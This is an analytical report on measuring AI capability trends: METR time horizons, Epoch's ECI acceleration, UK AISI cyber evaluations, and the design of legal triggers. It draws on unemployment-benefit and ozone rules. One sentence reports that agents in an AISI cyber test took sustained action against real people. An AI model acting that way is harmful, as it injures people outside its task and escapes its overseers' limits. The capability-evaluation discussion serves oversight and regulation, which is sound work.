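METR's analyst tried to measure this effect by making the data worse on purpose. The method adds random noise to the task lengths, refits the curve on 200 such datasets for each amount of noise, and records how much the horizon rises. It then extends the line backwards to the point where there would be no noise at all:

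$$\frac{\text{horizon with extra noise}}{\text{published horizon}} = e^{b\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of added noise relative to the noise already in the data, so $\lambda = 1$ doubles the noise and $\lambda = -1$ represents perfect timings. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published one. Adding as much noise again would then lengthen the horizon by about 57% on average. The effect in individual datasets ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the correction is very rough.

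A cruder check pointed to the same conclusion. Counting every task estimated at more than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, but some horizons were still above eight hours. The long horizons therefore don't depend entirely on a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated.

These errors overlap, so multiplying them together would count part of the same error twice. The standard curve puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and the version that gives all models the same slope puts it at a little over 8. After both are corrected for noise, the same-slope version gives 7 hours 51 minutes, only 13 minutes more than the standard curve. Much of the disagreement between the two curves therefore came from the noisy task lengths.

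### Why the slope is firmer than the levels

METR's original analysis treated the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on LessWrong at the end of November 2026, included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the doubling time. Random uncertainty in the times widened the intervals by only 14%. The squares of independent errors add, so a source of error about half as large as the existing ones combined ($\sqrt{1.14^2 - 1} \approx 0.55$) increases the total by 14%.

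Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. If METR's testers as a group differed from typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be 5 hours or 28. METR's estimate of the spread between single timings implies a similar factor, about 2.2. A mismatch that large is quite possible, given Witkin's criticism that METR recruited a small group through its own contacts.

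Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10%. If all human times are wrong by the same factor $c$, the trend line shifts but keeps its slope $b$:

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + a + b \times \text{release date}.$$

An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon about four months earlier or later than the chart implies. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, claims in its title that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, or about a year. Such an error would badly mislead an official who wants to know which jobs a model can do reliably today, but would matter much less to one planning for the next five years.

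The slope would change, though, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Suppose the testers on one-hour tasks worked at a typical pace and those on 16-hour tasks were 1.5 times as fast. A typical professional would then need 24 hours for the long tasks, so the two lengths would be 4.6 doublings apart instead of 4, and a measured doubling time of 4 months should be 3.5 months. That 13% change is larger than the change from any variation in the reanalysis. The reanalysis is also very new, and AI wrote practically all of its code, so someone should check it before a regulator relies on the 10%.

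Noise in task lengths can also distort the slope, because it affects some models more than others. METR found that it hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 36% lower than published, growth measured in doublings is 9% smaller since GPT-4 and a third smaller since GPT-5.

A slope also belongs to one definition of the quantity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* takes the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so the human success rate also falls along a curve, and the new horizon is where the two curves cross. If the models share a slope $\beta$ and the human curve has a shallower slope $\beta_h$, each doubling of the ordinary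 horizon moves the crossing point by

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta - \beta_h}$$

doublings. With a human slope 72% as steep as the models', that is 3.6 doublings, enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9. Neither doubling time is a mistake. The crossing point is a poor choice for an official series, though, because it runs off to infinity as the two slopes become equal, and a small error in either one changes it a great deal.

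### Comparing two models

In January, METR estimated 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5, with an interval that reached about 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. An official who sees the intervals overlap between 5 and 12 hours might conclude that the test can't tell the models apart.

The comparison between the two models may still be right even if both time horizons are wrong, because most of the width of their confidence intervals comes from the choice of tasks, and both models took the same tasks. For example, if METR happened to write unusually easy eight-hour tasks, both horizons would be too long.

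Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 48 | 2 |
| A fails | 12 | 38 |

A passes 50 tasks and B passes 60. Taken separately, their 95% intervals are 40–60% and 50–70%, which overlap. If the models had taken different tests, B's lead would be 10 points plus or minus 14, and could easily be luck. But they agree on 86 of the tasks, which therefore give no hint about which model is better. Of the other 14, B wins 12. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement and $n$ for the number of tasks, the standard error of the lead is

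$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{14 - 1}}{100} \approx 3.6\ \text{points}.$$

B's lead is therefore 10 points plus or minus 7, and B is very probably the better model on this kind of task.

The same method works for horizons. The program uses each random draw of tasks for both models, records the ratio of their horizons, and reports the interval for that ratio. METR's program draws separately for each model, so readers can't work out this interval from the published ones, but they can calculate it from the raw results that METR puts online. Fithian and Nguyen compared their statistical methods with the older one in the same way, taking the difference in prediction error on each of the 79 task families so that families that were hard to predict with both methods didn't add noise to the comparison.

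Pairing removes only the chance variation that two models share. Dropping the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% but generally changes other models' horizons by no more than 5–10%, so Opus 4.6's lead depends on which tasks are in the suite. A paired interval for Opus 4.6 against Opus 4.5 would still be fairly wide, which correctly reflects this dependence. Pairing also requires results from the same version of the suite, with scaffolds chosen by the same rule.

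### An entry that a regulator could use

METR's chart shows a dot and a vertical bar for each model. A regulator needs rather more than that, though it still fits on half a page. For Opus 4.6 the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours |
| 95% interval | 5.3 to 66 hours, for the choice of tasks and repeated runs only |
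| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, with the correction of 3 March 2026 |
| Tasks near the value | 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, 5 of them with measured human times; 5 tasks of 16 hours or more; none above 30 hours |
| Compared with the previous leader | About twice GPT-5.2; paired interval to be added |
| Other curves | As low as about 8 hours |
| Noise in human times | Correction gives about 7.6 hours, very uncertain |
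| Systematic error in human times | Could move every model's horizon 2.3-fold either way |
| Not measured | Better scaffolds; work that code can't score |

The producer should state the confidence level every time, because conventions differ. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its index, while METR gives 95% intervals. For the same data, a 95% interval is about a fifth wider than a 90% one if the errors follow a bell curve.

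The row on tasks near the value matters as much as the interval. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks have measured times, so the "12 hours" depends largely on researchers' estimates, and the interval doesn't account for errors in those estimates.

If a briefing has room for only one sentence, it should give the lower end of the estimate and say that Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of more than 5 hours on self-contained software tasks, as METR counts hours. Even the harshest combination in METR's March analysis gave 5 hours 9 minutes. That combination used only private tasks, corrected for noise in the human times and capped the success rate at 99.5%.

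## Telling a change in trend from noise

Even when officials know how uncertain each reading is, they have to judge whether a run of readings shows a change in trend. A trend break is a lasting change in a series' growth rate, which appears as a bend in the line on a logarithmic chart. But models' results scatter around any trend line, so a few strong models in a row can look just like a bend.

### Testing for a break

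The basic test compares one straight line with two. An analyst fits one line to all the readings and adds up the squared distances between the readings and the line ($R_1$). Then she fits one line before a certain date and another after it, and adds up the squared distances again ($R_2$). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because they have more freedom. She therefore divides the improvement by the number of extra parameters, $q$, and compares it with the scatter that remains:

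$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/q}{R_2/(n-k)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of readings and $k$ is the number of parameters in the two-line version. A large $F$ means the second line improves the fit more than chance normally would.

This version, named after the economist Gregory Chow, is valid only if the analyst chose the date for a reason outside the series, such as the release of the first reasoning model. If she tests a date because she saw a bend there on the chart, she has picked the point where noise is most likely to look like a change in trend.

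When nobody knows the date of a possible change in trend, a program can try every date and keep the one with the best fit, but this raises the risk of a false alarm. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% risk, would together have a 40% risk. Neighbouring dates share most of their readings, so the actual increase is smaller. In the textbook case, keeping the overall risk at 5% requires a change in slope of nearly 3 standard errors instead of 2.

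These tests look back over a finished record. A producer who adds a model every month or two can keep a running sum (CUSUM) instead:

$$S_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; S_{\text{old}} + z - 0.5)$$

Here $z$ is how far the new model lies above the old trend line, in units of the usual scatter. Subtracting 0.5 keeps small excesses from adding up. The producer raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a fixed limit, such as 4.

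### How long detection takes

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and models typically scatter by half a doubling around the line. The slope rises from 1/7 to 1/4 of a doubling per month, a difference of 0.107. The standard error of a slope is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scatter and the $t_i$ are the release dates. For evenly spaced models, this gives:

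| New models | Period | Slope change in standard errors | Chance of detection, date known (2 SE) | Chance of detection, date unknown (3 SE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 1.0 | 16% | 2% |
| 8 | 12 months | 2.4 | 66% | 27% |
| 9 | 14 months | 2.8 | 81% | 44% |

After six months, an official would most likely see nothing unusual. After 14 months, she would have a good chance of confirming a break if she knew its date in advance, but by then horizons would have grown about 11-fold instead of fourfold. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they are calculated as if she knew the old trend and the usual scatter exactly.

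Analysts can detect a break sooner by assuming that the new trend line starts where the old one ended. Under this assumption, the change estimated from the eight models is 4.3 standard errors instead of 2.4. But a one-off jump, such as the one Toby Ord attributes to Claude Mythos's larger training run, then counts as faster growth.

The running sum does fairly well in the same example. If a model comes out every two months and lies exactly on the new line, the sum passes 2 after eight months and reaches 4 after ten. A limit of 2 would give a false alarm about once in 39 readings, or every six and a half years, compared with about once in 340 readings for a limit of 4. Waiting two more months removes most of the false alarms if the old line is right. If the old line is slightly too flat, every later model adds to the sum, and the alarm eventually sounds even though the trend hasn't changed.

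### The bend of 2024

The best-documented break is in the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but it fits two joined trend lines to only the 17 that set a new record on release. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the join and kept the one that gave the smallest total squared distance between the lines and the scores.

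The best-fitting date for the bend was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration. To check that the bend justified the extra parameters, Epoch used two scores that penalise complexity, both of which are better when lower.

| | One line | Two joined lines |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 4 |
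| AIC (adds 2 per parameter) | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC (adds about 2.8 per parameter here) | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Both scores favour the bend, but they treat the break date as an ordinary parameter, which makes them lenient when the date was chosen by searching 5,000 candidates. Without the penalties, the bend improves the fit by 9.2 units. The textbook test that allows for such a search requires an improvement of about 8.7, the square of the "nearly 3" standard errors above. That threshold assumes a long series, and this one has only 17 points, so the evidence for a bend is good but not overwhelming.

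Epoch's resampling gives a similar impression. In 2,000 new sets of frontier models drawn from the data, the two-line version had the better AIC score in 90% of sets and the better BIC score in about 80%. The 90% intervals run from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, just after that interval ends. The mismatch may arise because the two fitted lines have to meet. If the first reasoning models brought a jump, joined lines could only fit it by bending before it happened.

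A later analysis supports this reading. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models without requiring the lines to meet. The record rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and by 6 for the others. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was almost 5 points above the other. If extended backwards, the lines cross in about February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was on sale. The jump and the faster growth are therefore probably both real, and April 2024 is a compromise date.

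Epoch had not compared its bend with a smooth acceleration, and Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, acknowledged that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made that comparison by testing eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon and two indices built from tests of mathematics and machine-learning puzzles (WeirdML). Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the following six months, added one more AI model to the data and repeated. It used this test instead of penalising complexity, since a curve that bends to follow noise predicts poorly.

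Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best on three measures, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best. Epoch suggests that WeirdML is unlike most of what companies have recently trained models for, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most breaks in trend. The measures that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so officials shouldn't assume the same speed-up in other fields.

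### The UK institute's cyber series

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had to decide whether surprising results from two models amounted to a new trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adapts METR's method to hacking. In each task of its narrow cyber suite, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a web application. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest.

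AISI calculates each model's 80% horizon from the success rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. To keep results comparable, AISI gives every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. The token limit may also flatten the trend, because newer models benefit most from larger budgets.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Its February 2026 estimate, based on data since late 2024, was 4.7 months. AISI recalculated the February figure leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the faster pace. But this check doesn't test the choice of start date. If the November estimate started earlier, some of the drop comes from leaving out the slower early period, as with METR's doubling times.

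Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored far above both trends. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. The test could no longer measure how long the models' horizons were, as with METR's readings at the top of its scale.

AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. It also declined to predict how the pace would develop, when AI would reach a particular threshold, or how the results would carry over to defended systems. This caution was right, because both models appeared in the same month, and two readings from one month can show a jump in level but give almost no information about the slope.

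Other measurements fit the February estimate better than a break in trend in April. AISI calculated from METR's 80% horizons that the time horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, built a separate series with ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

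AISI doesn't seem to have published a new doubling time since May. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people. It could resume most evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A pause like this leaves fewer readings in the months that matter for detecting a break in the trend.

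The next major result came on 1 December from a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The range had taken five months to design, build and secure. AISI now sees no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

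That is a much firmer statement than the one in May, and it rests on a different kind of evidence. A range that one model never solves and the next two always solve shows that the newer models are better, but not by how much. The result would look the same if their horizons were twice as long or 20 times as long. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit in the horizon series. A fault in the network's router made the attack easier than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. The December result makes it less likely that the spring models were a fluke, but it can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

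AISI also found that, on cyber tasks, models whose parameters anyone can download now trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The shrinking gap means that the downloadable models are passing through each level of ability faster than the closed models did, so the recent speed-up isn't confined to one or two companies.

### How to fake a break

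A series can bend when nothing about AI has changed. A new task suite is the most obvious cause, as METR's January revision showed.

A change in which models the producer tests can have the same effect. Suppose a company improves its models steadily but switches from yearly to monthly releases. A chart of the best model available on each day is on average six months out of date under the old schedule and about two weeks under the new one, so the switch adds more than five months of apparent progress. Epoch guards against this by drawing a straight line between records instead of holding the last record flat.

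Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. AISI first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and a later version became the first model to complete AISI's "Cooling Tower" range, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a producer uses the strongest version of the newest model but the launch versions of all the older ones, the end of the trend line tilts upwards.

Unreleased models, like those in METR's estimate for Anthropic, steepen the trend further. Suppose horizons double every four months, so a year's releases show three doublings. If the producer adds an internal model that the company will release four months later, the last reading is one doubling higher, and the doubling time appears to be three months. The producer can fix this by giving every model the same kind of date, such as when the company finished training it, or by running a separate series for internal models.

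Finally, a single model can bend the line, especially if it is the newest. Readings at the ends of a line pull hardest on its slope. Take eight models spread over twelve months on a seven-month doubling trend:

| Newest model's distance above the line | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| One doubling | 5.2 months |
| Two doublings | 4.2 months |

A model two doublings above the line would thus produce nearly the whole break in the earlier example. The newest model usually also has the widest interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was almost two and a half doublings above the estimate. Producers should therefore publish the doubling time with each model left out in turn, as AISI did, and give less weight to readings with wide intervals.

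### Curves that agree about the past

Even a series without these faults may not show what kind of growth it follows. The Bayesian reanalysis that estimated METR's 80% horizons to be ten times too long also fitted four curves to METR's enlarged suite, with models up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. One curve was a plain exponential, two grew faster than exponentially, and one levelled off. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one working month.

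A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. He guessed that a plain exponential or something slightly faster would do best over the whole period. The reanalysis then added the older models, and the four curves were still nearly tied. All of them fit the bend around 2024 poorly, because a smooth curve can't change slope abruptly. The reanalysis had not tested a line with a break in it, so the result doesn't count against Epoch's finding. It is also consistent with Epoch's own comparison, in which several faster-than-exponential curves did well and Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

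The reanalysis's claim about the 80% horizons held up less well. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mixed tasks whose human completion times were estimated with tasks whose times were measured, so that errors in the estimates looked like unpredictable variation in task difficulty.

To see why the growth curves are so hard to separate, suppose one horizon doubles every four months, while the other starts at the same pace but each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

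| Time elapsed | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time | Ratio of the horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.0 doublings | 3.4 doublings | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 6.0 doublings | 8.7 doublings | 6.5 |

After a year, the curves are 0.4 doublings apart, less than the scatter of a single model. After two years, the second curve's horizon is more than six times as long as the first's. The second curve would reach an infinite horizon after 40 months, which no real series can do, so it has to be wrong at some point.

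An official can notice that one of the curves is failing without choosing between them. Epoch's September analysis included the range in which the next record-setting model should fall if the current straight-line trend continues. For 1 January 2027, that range is 166.2 to 176.4 ECI points, and about one record in 20 should land above it by chance. Because Epoch published the range in advance, nobody can adjust it to fit the results. Two or three consecutive records above it would be good evidence that progress had sped up again.

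## Turning a series into a legal trigger

If the next few record-setting models landed above Epoch's range, officials would have good evidence of faster progress, but no law would require anyone to act on it. A legal trigger would. Its drafters have to decide what in the series sets it off, what happens next, and how sure the regulator has to be.

### Four forms

The simplest trigger is a fixed level, such as the compute thresholds in EU and American law. Companies can tell in advance whether they will cross it, but the level becomes outdated as models improve.

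A relative trigger moves with the frontier. For example, it can cover every model with a horizon at least half as long as the longest measured. A systematic error in the human times cancels out in the ratio between two models' horizons, so a relative trigger avoids one of the largest errors in the series. But it makes a company's duties depend on its competitors, as a moving compute threshold does.

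A trigger can also respond to the rate of change, for instance when the doubling time falls below four months. Such a trigger is hard to apply to a single company, because the rate describes the whole industry. It works better as a duty on the government, which could be required to review its thresholds within a month.

Finally, a trigger can combine several indicators. Suppose each of two indicators raises a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real danger 20% of the time, with independent errors. If the law requires both to signal danger, false alarms fall to 1% but misses rise to 36%. If it requires only one, misses fall to 4% but false alarms rise to 19%.

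Every form of trigger needs a rule for models that haven't been measured. METR skips some releases and publishes a time horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. A very strong model could therefore avoid a trigger based on time horizon because the test can't measure it. The law could treat an unmeasured frontier model as above the threshold until a measurement shows otherwise.

### How strong a consequence the number can bear

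| Consequence | Cost of a false alarm | What the series needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notification: the company informs officials | A few days of paperwork | A rough value |
| Review: officials or outside testers examine the model | Weeks of work for both sides | A value that is probably above the line |
| Presumption: duties apply unless the company shows they shouldn't | Months of compliance work | A published method that the company can repeat, and a procedure for rebuttal |
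| Prohibition: the company may not release or use the model | Lost revenue, and users lose the product | A value clearly above the line, confirmed on other tasks |

A presumption suits a noisy series fairly well because it makes the company, which has the best data, responsible for correcting mistakes. A prohibition needs much stronger evidence, including evidence that the measured ability causes the harm. Naam's comparison of test horizons with real office work is a good reason not to ban a model because of its horizon alone.

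The drafter also has to name the person who decides whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has no rule that outsiders can apply to decide this. In August the company placed itself below the threshold, but in November Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

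### Two lines and one reading

METR's reading for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. To turn this into the probability that the true horizon lies above a legal line, one has to assume a shape for the uncertainty. A simple choice is a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with its middle at 12 hours and a different spread on each side. The spread $s$ is 0.42 below 12 hours and 0.87 above, so that 2.5% of the probability lies beyond each end of the interval. For a line at $L$ hours,

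$$P(\text{true horizon} > L) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(12/L)}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The probability is about 83% for a line at 8 hours and 21% for a line at 24 hours.

Whether that is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Acting is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{late}}},$$

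where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of an unnecessary alarm and $C_{\text{late}}$ the cost of one that comes too late. At 83%, a regulator should act even if a false alarm costs almost five times as much as a late one. At 21%, it should act only if a late alarm costs nearly four times as much as a false one. For a notification, this is easily true, since a false alarm costs a few days of paperwork.

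The 83% is less reliable than it looks because the interval leaves out errors in the human times. Centering the curve on the noise-corrected horizon from METR (2026), 7 hours 38 minutes, with the same spread lowers the probability of being above 8 hours to about 48%. An official could defend a review of Opus 4.6 with either figure, but a ban based on the 83% would be hard to defend because the company's lawyers could cite the 48%.

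The probability in the formula covers only the measurement, so the harm from a late alarm has to be multiplied by the chance that the ability leads to that harm, which nobody can yet read off METR's chart. If a late alarm could do a thousand times as much harm as a false one, a regulator would be right to act on a very small probability that the line had been crossed, provided that crossing it meant catastrophe was likely. A 50% horizon of 24 hours on self-contained software tasks doesn't mean catastrophe is likely.

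### Guard bands

Inspectors of scales, fuel pumps and food face a similar problem. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls the solution a decision rule, a written rule for how inspectors should account for uncertainty when they accept or reject something.

The simplest decision rule compares the reading with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. If the reading is very close to the limit, the decision has up to a 50% chance of being wrong. The inspector can make one kind of mistake less likely by moving the deciding value away from the limit, but this makes the other kind more likely. The gap between the deciding value and the limit is called a guard band.

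Police use a guard band to protect drivers. In the guide's example, a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h. If officers write tickets only from 107 km/h, the chance that a ticketed driver broke the limit is at least 99.9%. For manufactured parts, the guard band usually goes on the other side of the limit. A common rule moves the deciding value inward by twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad part below 2.3%.

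For an 8-hour line, a regulator who wants 95% certainty before acting against a company would need a reading of

$$8 \times e^{1.645 \times 0.42} \approx 16\ \text{hours},$$

using the lower spread of Opus 4.6. That is exactly where METR's warning about unreliable readings begins, so the regulator could hardly ever enforce the rule on that suite.

A regulator who instead wants 95% certainty that a model is below the line needs a low reading. With an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite, the reading could be at most about 4 hours. On the old suite, where METR (2026) gave that model an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, the limit would have been 2.4 hours. Better measurement therefore benefits companies whose models are safely below the line.

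Between 4 and 16 hours, the regulator can't be confident either way. This zone is two doublings wide, so at the latest pace the frontier takes about seven months to cross it. The law could trigger a notification at 4 hours, a review at 8 and a presumption at 16.

A second reading can narrow the zone. Food inspectors use one when testing for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. The limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory in the guide treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above, then runs a separate confirmation test. For an AI model, the second test has to use different tasks. Averaging two independent readings would shrink the spread from 0.42 to 0.30 and lower the 16-hour mark to 13 hours.

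### Setting the line early enough

A trigger at the dangerous level itself comes too late, because safeguards take time. If officials and companies need $T$ months and the quantity doubles every $D$ months, the line has to be at

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = L_{\text{danger}} \times 2^{-T/D}.$$

Suppose a government decided that a 40-hour horizon called for new safeguards. If the next frontier model were two months away, testing it took half a month and putting the safeguards in place took six months, the total delay would be 8.5 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the trigger should then be about 8 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it could be 17 hours. Fox's advice to watch the slope more than the current point therefore applies even to a fixed trigger. Drafters should use the shortest plausible doubling time and recalculate the trigger when the trend changes.

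### Extended unemployment benefits

The United States has used a statistical trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. People who have used up their regular benefits can get up to 13 or 20 more weeks if unemployment in their state is high enough. The federal government and the state each pay half, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016) sets out the rules. The original trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the number of people claiming benefits as a share of workers in insured jobs. The extra weeks of benefits begin when the 13-week average is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. The second condition, called the look-back, restricts the programme to states where unemployment is high and rising. States may also adopt a rule that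 has no look-back but requires a rate of 6%.

In the recession of the early 1990s, the insured unemployment rate did not trigger extended benefits in many states. In 1992 Congress let states add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which comes from a survey. The three-month average must be at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the average for the same months in either of the two previous years. If the average is at least 8% and meets the same 110% test, people get 20 weeks of benefits instead of 13.

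The insured rate is the more exact number, since it comes from complete records of claims, while the survey has sampling error. But someone whose regular benefits run out leaves the insured rate without having found a job. Arizona's readings in late 2020, from the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) for 15 November and from the Department of Labor's notices for the following month, show what can happen:

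| Notice | Insured rate | Total rate | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November | 5.70% | 7.8% | On since June |
| 6 December | 4.78% | 6.9% | To end on 12 December |
| 20 December | 4.16% | 7.4% | Off |

Arizona's extended unemployment benefits ended when the insured unemployment rate fell below 5%, although the total rate was well above 6.5% and 50% higher than a year earlier. The optional trigger, based on the total rate, would have kept them going. AI regulators face a similar choice between compute, which companies can measure fairly precisely but which is becoming a weaker indicator of capability, and test results, which are noisy but more directly related to the danger.

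Small details of the calculation also affect whether a state meets the trigger conditions. Until 2011 the department truncated the look-back ratio to two decimals. A state whose rate had risen from 8.1% to 8.9% had a ratio of 1.0988, which became 109% and missed the 110% condition. The department then switched to rounding, which gives 110%, because truncation makes little sense for a figure that already has sampling error.

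The look-back caused a different problem after 2008. A state whose unemployment stays very high for several years stops satisfying it, because the rate is no longer rising. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare their rates with three earlier years instead of two. An AI trigger that required both a high level and recent growth would likewise switch off if models reached a dangerous level and stopped improving.

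To avoid rapid switching, the programme has to stay on or off for at least 13 weeks after each change. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would switch on a tier of benefits when unemployment is high, but switch it off only when unemployment has fallen and the share of prime-age adults with a job has risen by 0.2 percentage points. A safety regulator has good reason to do the same, using one indicator to start a duty and requiring two to end it.

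The triggers haven't replaced political decisions. Congress has set up temporary programmes of extra benefits nine times, and no state qualified for the permanent programme in fiscal 2025. A U.S. Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), includes a section on improving the triggers, which began 55 years earlier.

### Three years of ozone

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates a noisier quantity, ground-level ozone, which a few hot, still days can raise whatever local industry does. Its 2015 standard sets a limit of 70 parts per billion, which the agency compares with a value called the design value.

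For each day, the EPA takes an ozone monitor's highest eight-hour average. For each year, it takes the fourth-highest of these daily values, so the three worst days have no effect. It averages the yearly values over three years and drops the decimals to get the monitor's design value. An area's design value is that of its worst monitor.

If the fourth-highest values at a monitor in three consecutive years are 68, 75 and 69, the average is 70.7, which is rounded down to 70, and the area meets the standard. If the next year's value is 73, the 68 drops out, the average rises to 72.3 and the area fails. Without averaging, the area would have passed, failed, passed and failed over the four years, which would have made it very hard for factories to plan.

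To show that the air meets the ozone standard, a monitor needs valid readings on at least 90% of the days in the ozone season, averaged over the three years. A monitor with less data can still show that the air violates the standard. States can ask the EPA to exclude days affected by exceptional events such as wildfires, but they have to prove that the event affected the readings.

Areas further above the limit have much stricter duties but more time to comply. An area slightly above it counts as "marginal" and has three years, while an "extreme" area has 20. A large new plant must secure cuts elsewhere of 1.1 tons for every ton it will emit in a marginal area and 1.5 tons in an extreme one. A monitoring error of one part per billion therefore matters less than it would if the duties for extreme areas began at 71 parts per billion.

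Three-year averaging would be useless for a time horizon. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold in three years, and the average would describe models nobody uses any more. Averaging over time helps with a quantity that fluctuates around a level. For one that grows this fast, the regulator has to average results from different sets of tasks measured at the same time. The rules on gaps, exclusions and graded duties would carry over well.

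### What companies do at the line

Companies change their behaviour when crossing a legal threshold costs them money. French labour law puts many duties on firms with 50 or more employees, including a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms just below 50 employees than just above in data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

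Some of those firms really stayed small, while others may only have counted their employees differently. Later French studies found much less bunching in payroll records than in the numbers firms declared. An AI regulator can use better records to stop companies from understating their size, but it can only stop them from staying below the threshold by making the requirements increase more gradually there.

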